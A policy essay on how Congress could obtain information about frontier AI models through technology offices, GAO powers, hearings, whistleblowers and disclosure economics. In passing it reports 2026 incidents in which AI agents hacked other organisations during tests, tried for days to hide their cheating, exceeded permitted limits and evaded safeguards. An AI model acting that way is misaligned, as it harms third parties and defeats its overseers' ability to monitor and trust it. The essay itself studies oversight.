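Private organisations fill some of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains congressional staff through a conservative AI fellowship and co-sponsors a programme that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics say these fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar broadly favours them but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for people it could hire itself.

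### Germany, Britain and the European Parliament

European parliaments still have technology assessment offices like the one Congress closed. The German Bundestag established its office in 1990, and a research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract. The office completed a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In it, Steffen Albrecht explained how language models work, how people might use them and what the effects might be. The Bundestag's research committee discussed the study at a public hearing in April 2023.

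Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) specialises in short briefings. Its staff and visiting doctoral students interview people in universities, industry and government, and outside experts review the drafts. A POST briefing from January 2024, *Policy implications of artificial intelligence*, outlined AI's possible benefits and harms and the debate over regulation for members of both houses.

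The European Parliament's research service writes its own briefings and commissions longer studies from academics. In March 2023 it published a two-page paper, *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, which explained systems such as ChatGPT to members who were deciding how the AI Act should treat such systems.

These offices showed that they could work quickly, but they were explaining technology that companies had already released, and none of them can compel a company to open its files. The Bundestag and the European Parliament would not have learned about an unreleased model from their own researchers.

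### Proposals to bring the office back

OTA's supporters came closest to reviving it in 2019, when the House passed a spending bill with $6 million for it. The Senate left the money out while it waited for a study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments.

The Academy's panel recommended that Congress instead strengthen GAO and CRS and appoint a science and technology adviser with a small office (Thomas 2019, *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*). The adviser would help committees recruit specialists and commission studies of emerging issues. The panel accepted that an office like OTA would be a strong source of advice, but thought it would be hard to establish and vulnerable to the politics that had closed the original. It also found that Congress lacked the staff to absorb the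 information it was already receiving.

Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, leads the campaign to revive OTA. His aide Yuri Beckelman replied that it was not the panel's place to decide what Congress could defend politically. He thought an adviser would be harder to defend than an office with a bipartisan board whose members used its work. The final spending law included no money for OTA.

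Takano has kept trying to revive OTA. His 2019 bill had 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican. Later versions attracted fewer supporters, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats signed a request for $6 million in the 2026 budget to restart OTA.

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced a new bill, H.R. 10946, to rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The bill's sponsors include three other Democrats and Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also introduced the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte's support is important because suspicion that OTA was biased came mostly from his party. In *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), from Rep. Don Beyer's office, Takano describes Congress as "flying blind into the future".

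The bill responds to the old complaints. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work, according to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. The office could also employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. This would bring in people who understand the newest models, but an engineer on leave from a frontier developer would have a conflict of interest and probably a duty to keep the employer's secrets. The bill specifies no funding and faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

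The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft for members of Congress to adopt, takes up the Academy's idea of an adviser but does not specify an amount of funding. The leaders of the two chambers would appoint the adviser for five years from six candidates, three from CRS and three from GAO's technology team. Any member could ask the adviser's office for help, whereas OTA took requests for studies only from committee chairs and its own leadership. The office would also arrange monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". Companies already brief Congress, so these briefings would add independent expertise only if the office's own staff questioned what the companies presented.

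How much Congress would have to spend depends on its ambitions. OTA's final budget of $22 million would be about $45 million today, or roughly $225,000 for each of its 200 or so staff and contractors. At that rate, $6 million would pay for fewer than 30 people. Graves told Transformer that a true equivalent of OTA would now cost closer to $100 million. For comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent $26 million.

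Members would also have to use the office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new OTA will last only if members come to see it as the first place to take their questions, and bring them early.

### Who can demand information

Most of the case for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is that Congress needs people who can explain technical evidence. A congressional analyst can tell a committee how the conditions of a published test limit what its result shows, and which developer's system card leaves out a test that the others report.

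Technical staff need access to find results that nobody has published, and the law gives Congress's support agencies far more access to the government than to private companies.

| Body | Records of federal agencies | Records of private companies |
|---|---|---|
| OTA's staff | Agencies had to supply information on request | Whatever companies agreed to share |
| OTA's board | Subpoena by majority vote | Subpoena by majority vote |
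| GAO | Right to inspect records, enforceable in court with some exceptions | Subpoena only where a law or the company's agreement already gives GAO access |
| Adviser under the *Tech CONNECT Act* draft | Agencies must disclose information on request unless a law prohibits it | No power to demand records |

The U.S. Code still includes the subpoena power of OTA's board (*Technology Assessment Board*, 2024). By majority vote, the board can require witnesses to attend and to produce "books, papers, and documents", with no exception for private companies. Each party has six seats and a majority is seven votes, so a subpoena needs support from at least one member of each party. This would protect companies from a purely partisan investigation, but it would also let either party block a subpoena by voting together. The section does not specify how the board could enforce a subpoena if a company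 refused.

GAO's general powers to obtain records are in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*. If a federal agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can request it in writing, and the agency has 20 days to respond. If the agency still refuses, GAO can report the refusal to Congress and sue 20 days later. It cannot sue over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, which might include the NSA's tests of AI models. The president or the budget director can also block a lawsuit over certain kinds of records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations.

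Legislators can use GAO to pursue the findings that CAISI stopped publishing in 2026. GAO's policy is to treat requests from a committee's senior minority member like those from its chair, so Representative Khanna could have asked GAO to examine CAISI's records. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, GAO could also ask the Commerce Department for developers' confidential reports, unless Congress barred it from seeing them.

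GAO can subpoena a private company's records only when it already has a right of access to them. Federal contracts commonly give it access to records directly connected with the contract. If an AI company sold a model to the Pentagon, GAO might be able to see records about that sale, but it would have no general right to see the company's tests of a different, unreleased model.

Congress has granted wider access in particular industries. After the 1973–74 oil embargo, legislators doubted the energy figures that oil companies supplied. A 1975 law let the Comptroller General examine energy companies' books to check the information they had given the government. GAO had to do so if a committee responsible for energy asked. According to a note in the U.S. Code, it also had to send Congress a yearly report of any deficiencies it found until 1996. Another energy statute, the U.S. Code's *Comptroller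 General, powers and duties*, lets courts punish companies that defy GAO's subpoenas and includes rules on trade secrets. The Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas by Comptroller General* sets out a similar subpoena power for programmes under the Social Security Act.

A comparable law for frontier developers would let GAO check a company's published test results against its internal records. GAO would need staff who could read the logs, but it already has a technology team to build on.

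### What GAO could not find out about AI

GAO's studies of generative AI show what a capable staff can learn without such a law. Senators Gary Peters of Michigan and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, asked GAO to examine the technology. For one study published in October 2024, GAO interviewed representatives of eight companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. It also reviewed the companies' published documents.

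GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes what the companies told the agency about their safety practices. Several said they tested models for hacking ability, for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for the ability to copy themselves without human help. GAO did not report the results of those tests, and it said it had not evaluated whether the companies' practices worked.

GAO also asked how companies chose the data they trained their models on. The companies gave only general descriptions and said the details were proprietary. Without those details, GAO wrote, "we cannot evaluate the efficacy" of the processes companies used to make the data comply with their privacy and safety policies. A senator who read the study would have learned which safeguards the companies said they used, but not how well those safeguards worked.

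The next study appeared in April 2025, nearly two years after the senators had asked for it, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report* (2025), from Sen. Edward Markey's office. It covered AI's effects on people and the environment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that definitive statements about the risks to people are difficult, partly because the technology is changing quickly and partly because developers "do not disclose some key technical information". Companies also generally did not report how much energy and water their AI systems used. GAO listed better data collection as an option for policymakers, but warned that companies might not want to release information they considered proprietary.

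GAO learned much more when it studied the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI systems, and GAO used those from 11 agencies to count the uses of generative AI, which rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. The counts relied on the agencies' own reports, but every agency had to answer the same question, and GAO had a legal right to inspect the underlying records.

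### What a revived office would have known

Suppose Congress had restored OTA with its old powers in 2025, and that in early 2026 the model that took over the replica bank network was in use only inside the company that developed it. OTA's analysts would have found no system card for it. They also could not have insisted on seeing any summary the developer had sent to California, because the 1972 act gives OTA a right to information only from federal agencies.

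If CAISI or the NSA had tested the model, the analysts could have requested the results under the same act, but only if they knew or guessed that a test had taken place. If no federal agency had seen the model, the analysts could only have asked the company. GAO's interviews suggest the company would probably have said that it tests its models for hacking ability but cannot discuss the details.

OTA could not have set up its own simulated bank, because the act forbids it to operate laboratories or test facilities. It could have hired a university or a nonprofit such as METR to run the test, but the contractor would still have needed the developer's permission to use the model.

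The board's remaining option would have been a subpoena. A demand for the company's "safety evaluations" might have missed the three takeovers if managers had classified the test as a trial run. OTA's analysts could have drafted a better demand, asking for the logs of every attempt to attack a simulated network, including abandoned tests, along with the model version, safeguards and token budget for each. Seven board members would then have had to vote for it without knowing that there was anything to find.

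## The case for questioning companies directly

On 10 August 2026, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote that the chief executives "should answer questions under oath" and that the public should also hear from independent experts. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently announced that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. The members wanted to know what had caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent.

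Legislatures can question companies without creating a new office, agency or licensing scheme, because committees can already summon witnesses and demand documents. They can also question the people who made the decisions. In a July open letter to Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) stressed that OpenAI itself had designed the tests. Live witnesses can also clarify vague wording. A member who is unsure what "some improvement on cybersecurity tasks" means in a system card can ask the company's head of testing, and ask again if the answer is still unclear.

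Public answers also leave a record that anyone can compare with later ones. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that he favoured licensing some AI models. Two years later, he told them that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

Other proposals would organise the questioning better. Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman from California, wants the House to turn its AI task force into a select committee with its own staff and the power to put witnesses under oath. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) calls for an inquiry that examines systemic failures and leads to regulation. Such an inquiry would have to look beyond what one executive knew.

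### What a false or partial answer can cost

The legal risk of misleading Congress depends less on an oath than the Democrats' letter might suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that the general federal law against false statements applies whether or not the speaker is under oath. A person who lies about something that matters to an inquiry can go to prison for up to five years, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. Fines can reach $250,000 for a person, $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence. The law covers letters, emails, telephone calls and interviews with staff, according to the Carl Levin Center's *Key Laws & OLC Opinions*. In 2018 Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees.

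The U.S. *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996* limits how the federal law against false statements applies to Congress. Apart from administrative matters such as procurement, the law covers only an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. Lying to a committee's investigators is therefore a crime, but telling the same lie to a group of interested members probably isn't.

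| Form | Federal penalty for a false answer | Federal penalty for an incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Private demonstration | Probably none, unless it is part of a committee's investigation or review | None |
| Voluntary briefing | Up to 5 years in prison if it is part of a committee's investigation or review | Usually none |
| Letter with questions | Up to 5 years if a committee is investigating; probably none if members write on their own | Usually none |
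| Public testimony without an oath | Up to 5 years if the hearing is part of an investigation or review | Usually none |
| Sworn testimony | Up to 5 years, for a false statement or for perjury | None for perjury if every statement is literally true |
| Subpoena | The same as for other testimony or documents | Up to 1 year for refusing to appear, answer or hand over documents |

Leaving out information is usually legal because prosecutors can charge a person with concealment only if the law required disclosure. A witness who withholds information to frustrate a committee's inquiry may be guilty of obstruction, which carries up to five years in prison. But prosecutors would have to prove an improper purpose, and a company could argue that it was protecting trade secrets.

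Perjury is hard to prove even when a witness has clearly misled people. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out the perjury conviction of the film producer Samuel Bronston. When a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one, and didn't mention that he had had one too. The Court ruled that his answer was literally true and that it was the questioner's job to press for a better one. Under the general perjury law, prosecutors must also support one witness's word with a second witness or other trustworthy evidence.

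Suppose a senator asks a chief executive under oath whether the company's model can break into a bank. The executive replies that the model refused every such request in the company's published tests. The answer is true but leaves out unpublished tests, in which the model took over its target in three of ten attempts. To learn about them, the senator would have to notice the word "published" and ask about the other tests.

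A subpoena puts more pressure on someone who stays silent, but Congress relies on prosecutors and courts to enforce it. The House or Senate can refer a person who defies one to a federal prosecutor. By statute, the prosecutor has a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the Justice Department, which the president controls, maintains that it may decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Depositions in Congressional Investigations* explains that the Senate can also sue a private company under a statute that does not cover the House. Either chamber could in theory detain a person itself, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

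California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply even at a private demonstration, so a large developer could be fined under state law without having broken any federal law.

### Briefings and demonstrations

In 2026 the companies mostly met members of Congress in private. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee's staff separate classified briefings in April, which an aide described to Axios as "proactive engagement". OpenAI said it had briefed several other committees that week. In July Senator Mark Warner arranged to meet OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, days after news of OpenAI's hacking incident. Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*.

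Questioning a company in private lets it discuss an unfixed security flaw without telling criminals about it. But the academics and rival engineers who might spot an error or omission never hear what the company said.

Demonstrations can impress members more than briefings do. Andrew Garbarino, the Homeland Security Committee's chairman, called Anthropic's banking demonstration "scary". The News International reported that he also praised the president's order on AI and hacking and backed the federal framework that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed.

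A demonstration can establish that a model is able to do something at least once. How much more members can learn from it depends on whether the company chose which attempt to show. Suppose one model breaks into the replica bank network 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. If the company runs the attack once, in front of the members, the stronger model is nine times as likely to succeed. If the company makes ten attempts beforehand and shows the best one, the stronger model will almost certainly have a success to show, and the weaker one will have one 65% of the time. Members are then only about 1.5 times as likely to see a success with the stronger model, so a success is only weak evidence of which model they are looking at.

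Anthropic's demonstration was live, and there is no sign that the company picked its best attempt. But a company can rehearse a live demonstration against the same target until it knows the attack works, and the audience would see the same thing whether or not it had rehearsed.

A staged success also doesn't show whether a rival's model, or one that anyone can download, could do the same. A staged failure is even weaker evidence, because a company that wanted to reassure a committee could show its model refusing. Members could fix much of this by setting the conditions themselves. They could have GAO's technology team choose the target, agree on the number of attempts in advance, and run an older model and a competitor's on the same task.

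Another briefing that April did show members something that outsiders could repeat. It showed how jailbroken models could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, told reporters that most of the material was "readily off the shelf", so a sceptical member could have asked an aide to test it.

### Briefings without the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, invited no company speakers to the one-hour private briefing he arranged for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated OpenAI's incident as an outsider.

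Cotra could tell senators what the evidence showed without having to defend OpenAI, but none of the three speakers could say what a company had found and not disclosed. Sanders also chose speakers who would support his view that AI poses "extraordinary dangers", so a senator who wanted to test that view would have needed to hear from others too.

In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to invite developers, independent experts and officials to brief them, and to help members who do not sit on the relevant committees (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Hearing from all three groups would make it easier to notice when their accounts differ. But a caucus is a voluntary association that cannot issue subpoenas, and lying to one is probably not a federal crime.

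### Letters in the summer and an empty chair in September

The Democrats who wrote to Johnson could not call the hearing themselves, because members of the minority party can't convene hearings or issue subpoenas (The Next Web, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*). Johnson had met Altman in June and called the meeting productive. That month, Altman urged Congress to pay for AI testing instead of requiring approval of models.

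On the same day, 29 Democratic members also sent OpenAI 23 questions, and 22 members wrote to Anthropic. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, they asked OpenAI about, among other things, a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. The members set a deadline of 24 August.

OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to Rep. Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the effort, the company mentioned earlier incidents in a footnote but did not describe or count them (Casar, 2026). It referred him to its blog post, a conference talk and outside assessments, and did not release its logs. Casar complained that no OpenAI document had "described, confirmed, or denied" the disconnected monitoring. The members had also asked Anthropic how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits during internal use in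 the past year. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by Casar's office, lists this among the questions Anthropic did not address.

Neither company risked a federal penalty for leaving questions unanswered. Even a false answer would probably have gone unpunished, because the members wrote on their own authority and not a committee's. The letters were still useful because they turned a general complaint about secrecy into a public list of specific questions the companies had declined to answer.

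A letter from a committee carries more weight. On 31 July Ogles, who chairs a Homeland Security subcommittee, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, asked Altman for a briefing. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) cited a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI took a week to notice its models' hacking. If OpenAI's staff lied in that briefing, prosecutors could argue that they lied in a subcommittee's review.

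On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs another subcommittee, opened an investigation of OpenAI. He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to the Deccan Chronicle. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and that the outside evaluators it allowed in had "limited visibility", CyberScoop reported. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

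Hawley held a hearing on 30 September and invited Altman, who declined (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An invitation, unlike a subpoena, carries no penalty for refusing. Much of the account of the OpenAI incident came from Chris Painter, the president of METR, who testified that the company had launched about 10,000 AI agents in the test and that roughly 700 had taken part in the attack. He also said the agents had tried for days to hide their cheating.

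Painter could say this because OpenAI had let outside investigators in. According to Casar, they had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The senators still relied on what OpenAI had agreed to show, though they heard it from someone outside the company.

Committee chairs do subpoena AI companies when they choose to. In November 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). Jordan asked about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over their rules on online speech, not about what its models could do. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the 2026 incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over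 incidents involving its AI models*, but the company will answer to a prosecutor, not to legislators.

### What hearings tell Congress

The witnesses a committee invites affect what it learns. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You studied this in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), using records of 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018. They classified the 755,540 witnesses by type of organisation and used the testimony to measure how much analytical information each type provided.

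Research on committee hearings has found that the amount of analysis in testimony varies with the type of witness, so a committee that changes its witness list may hear more or less of it. Partisan considerations also affect how much committees turn to outsiders and which ones they ask. A chair who wants to embarrass a company may invite different people from one who wants to understand a test.

A measure of this kind assesses only what witnesses say, so it misses anything they leave out. A company scientist could spend an hour carefully analyzing nine tests for a committee and not mention the tenth. The tobacco and Facebook cases show how Congress learned of such omissions.

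### The tobacco executives

On 14 April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. Representative Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive. All seven said they believed it was not.

Within a month, the *New York Times* reported on internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had secretly copied thousands of pages. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that "nicotine is addictive".

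The Justice Department investigated the executives but never charged them with perjury. Their wording probably helped them. Each had testified to his own belief, so prosecutors would have had to prove what he privately thought, and a 30-year-old memo by someone else could not do that. The executives had answered a clear question under oath, in public and on television, which is everything the Democrats asked for in 2026.

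The hearing did produce one important result. When members pressed the head of Philip Morris, he agreed to release a former company scientist, Victor DeNoble, from a confidentiality agreement. Two weeks later DeNoble and a colleague told the subcommittee about their experiments at Philip Morris in the early 1980s, in which rats pressed levers to give themselves nicotine. The company had closed their laboratory and stopped them from publishing.

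### Facebook and the senators

In March 2021 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about social media and children's mental health. He replied that research he had seen suggested that using social apps to connect with other people could be good for mental health.

In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led a consumer protection subcommittee, wrote to Facebook to ask whether its own research had found harm to teenagers. The company sent a six-page reply that did not include its studies. It said it knew of no consensus about how much screen time was too much, and that it kept internal research confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff.

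On 14 September the *Wall Street Journal* described some of that research. Researchers at Facebook, which owns Instagram, had written on a 2019 slide that "we make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving the company. Facebook objected that some of the studies were small and that many teenagers had said Instagram helped them with other problems. The objection had some merit, but senators could not weigh it until they had seen the studies.

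Nobody faced charges over the reply. The senators had asked the right question with a subcommittee's authority, and they still received a letter that left out the answer. In September 2026, Blumenthal wrote to a technology company again, telling Altman of new evidence that OpenAI's agents had evaded its safeguards more extensively than it had "previously disclosed" (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026).

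A British committee also learned more from documents than from inviting Zuckerberg to testify. He repeatedly declined to appear before the House of Commons media committee in 2018. That November, the committee's chair ordered an American software executive visiting London to hand over internal Facebook emails that his company had obtained in a lawsuit. The committee published them in December.

### Protection for people inside AI companies

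Williams and Haugen each gave outsiders documents they had copied without their employer's permission. Brown & Williamson took Williams to court. Haugen had more protection because she also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled investors, and federal law protects people who report such fraud. That law gives much less protection to an engineer whose company has left a test result out of a report but has misled nobody about its finances.

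In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Weeks earlier, news reports had revealed that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to make the promise.

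Suppose an engineer watched the three bank takeovers and later saw that the company had left them out of its report. SB 53 would protect her only if her job involved managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a colleague in sales who saw the same results would not qualify. SB 53 also does not mention reports to legislators. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony before a public body, but only about suspected violations of the law.

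The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting workers who tell members of Congress that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Employment contracts could not remove that protection. The act would also give the engineer a way around the terms that limit what Apollo Research can publish from its conversations with OpenAI's staff, because members of Congress have not agreed to those terms.

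Legal protection helps whistleblowers who lose their jobs sue for compensation, but many engineers own shares in their employer and may fear for their careers even if they win. A committee would also need documents to test an engineer's account, and the right to report a danger does not always include the right to copy files. Employees also cannot report what nobody has noticed, as with the earliest of Anthropic's hacking incidents.

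A committee can use Waxman's method without a new law by publicly asking an executive to release former employees from their confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo, who testified at Hawley's hearing, had left OpenAI in 2024, before the models in the incident existed. If Altman had attended, senators could have asked him to let people who had worked on those models speak.

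## Does a developer's silence reveal bad results?

In August 2026 members of Congress asked Anthropic how often its models had exceeded their permitted limits during internal use, and Anthropic did not address the question. Members who cannot force a company to answer can still consider what its silence implies. Economists have studied silent sellers since the early 1980s, and some concluded that buyers can infer from a seller's silence that it has something bad to hide. If the same were true of AI developers, legislatures would have little need for reporting laws, because every company with tolerable results would publish them to avoid being suspected of terrible ones.

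### How silence can give a seller away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows the number. He may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". In the same way, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. This result holds even though he has no competitors and no continuing relationship with the buyer, which ought to make it easy to mislead people.

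The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose every developer has tested its model for safety, on a scale from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (safest), and the scores are spread evenly. If no developer published its score, legislators would guess 50 for each, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Those still silent would then average 25, so every developer above 25 would publish, then every developer above 12.5, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero would have nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling.

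Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport them. The buyer treats anything missing as unfavourable, so the salesman shows everything. Milgrom pointed out that this requires the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Put together, the two arguments need several conditions:

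- The audience knows that the seller has the information.
- The seller can prove it at no cost, and cannot lie about it.
- The audience knows which results the seller would want to hide.
- The audience notices what is missing and assumes the worst.
- Assuming the worst costs the seller something.

### Apples and AI models

AI companies come closest to meeting the condition about lying, since some false statements can already bring fines or prison. The condition about proof is harder to meet, because an outsider who cannot see how a test was run can neither judge its result nor repeat it. Grossman set aside cases where claims are hard to prove. He wrote that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to give the patient four years of medical school. A committee aide who has never heard of elicitation would have similar trouble understanding a developer's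 test results.

Publishing can also harm a developer, because details of a successful attack help criminals and competitors. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works through a model of this kind by Verrecchia (1983). Suppose the harm from publishing equals 10 points on the safety scale. A developer will publish only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score legislators assume for silent companies. If everyone below some threshold T stays silent, the silent companies average T/2, so T − 10 = T/2 and the threshold is 20. If the harm is 25 points, the threshold is 50 and half of all developers stay silent. Legislators would then be wrong to assume the worst of any one of them. A private briefing reduces the harm, which is a point in favour of closed sessions.

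Legislators may also misjudge which results a company wants to hide. Grossman's buyers know that the seller wants them to believe there are more apples. An AI company wants customers and investors to think its model is highly capable, but it may want legislators to think the same model is harmless. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes another party more likely to act against it, and the firm may disclose only moderate results. Similarly, an AI company might publish hacking scores high enough to impress buyers but not high enough to alarm a committee. Its silence could then mean that the model did either badly or alarmingly well.

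Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, modelled a monopolist some of whose customers are unaware that its product might have a harmful effect. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose. Similarly, a member of Congress who does not know that developers can test a model without its safeguards will not notice when a system card omits that test. If Garbarino is right about how few of his colleagues understand AI, most members of Congress are like the unaware customers.

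Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's facts, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and an aide has time for three. If the developer reports its best three, they will average about 90. To correct for this selection, the aide has to know how many tests the developer ran. An aide who knows there were 20 can assume that the other 17 scored below the lowest of the three, averaging about 43, which brings the estimate for the whole set back to 50. An aide who thinks there were only three will estimate about 90.

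Finally, Grossman's suspicious buyer punishes the seller by offering less money, but a committee has no price to lower. To act on a suspicion, legislators need a majority for a bill, a hearing or a subpoena, and the Democrats who complained about the companies' silence in 2026 did not have one. A bank that a model might attack also cannot penalize the developer for silence unless it is a customer.

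### When there may be nothing to report

Anthropic may know how often its models exceeded their limits and dislike the number, or it may never have counted. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold information that would not hurt their company's earnings if released. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers with no news have average prospects, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

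A small example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose 120 developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each has a 75% chance of having test results, so 90 have results and 30 do not. A developer with results may publish them or stay silent. A developer without results cannot prove that it has none. Every developer wants legislators to estimate its score as high as possible.

A developer with results compares its score with the estimate that legislators give to silent companies, and it stays silent if its score is lower. The threshold for publishing, T, is therefore equal to that estimate, which anyone can work out:

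1. The 30 developers without results average 50.
2. Of the 90 with results, a share of T/100 score below the threshold and hide. That makes 0.9T developers, and they average T/2.
3. Legislators cannot tell the two groups apart, so they give every silent company the combined average: T = (30 × 50 + 0.9T × T/2) / (30 + 0.9T).
4. The solution is T = 33⅓. Thirty developers hide their results, and those results average about 17. With the 30 that have no results, that makes 60 silent companies with an average of 33⅓.

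Half of the developers are silent, and half of the silent ones are hiding results. Each developer that hides results gets an estimate about twice as high as its group should get, and the 30 honest developers that have no results get an estimate of 33 when they should get 50.

For any probability p that a developer has results, the same steps give the equation pT² + 200(1 − p)T − 10,000(1 − p) = 0. Its positive solution is T = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

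| Chance that a developer has results | Threshold for publishing | Developers that stay silent | Developers that hide results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% | 21% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% | 22% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When legislators are certain that every developer has results, no developer hides them, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. At 90% certainty, almost a third of developers stay silent. At 99%, a tenth do, and nine out of ten of those are hiding bad results, so a legislator would usually be right to infer this from a developer's silence.

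How confidently legislators can infer bad results from a developer's silence depends on the question. Several companies have told GAO that they test their models for hacking ability, so if one of them published nothing about it, legislators should be very suspicious. They have much less reason to think that a particular company has built a replica of a bank's network and attacked it with the safeguards off. The narrower the question, the more plausible it is that the company never ran the test, and the easier it is to conceal a bad result by saying nothing.

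Silence can also hide bad results when tests sometimes go wrong. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is occasionally inconclusive. He reports good results but says nothing after a bad or inconclusive one. AI tests go wrong often enough to make this plausible, since a model may get stuck on something irrelevant or the software may crash.

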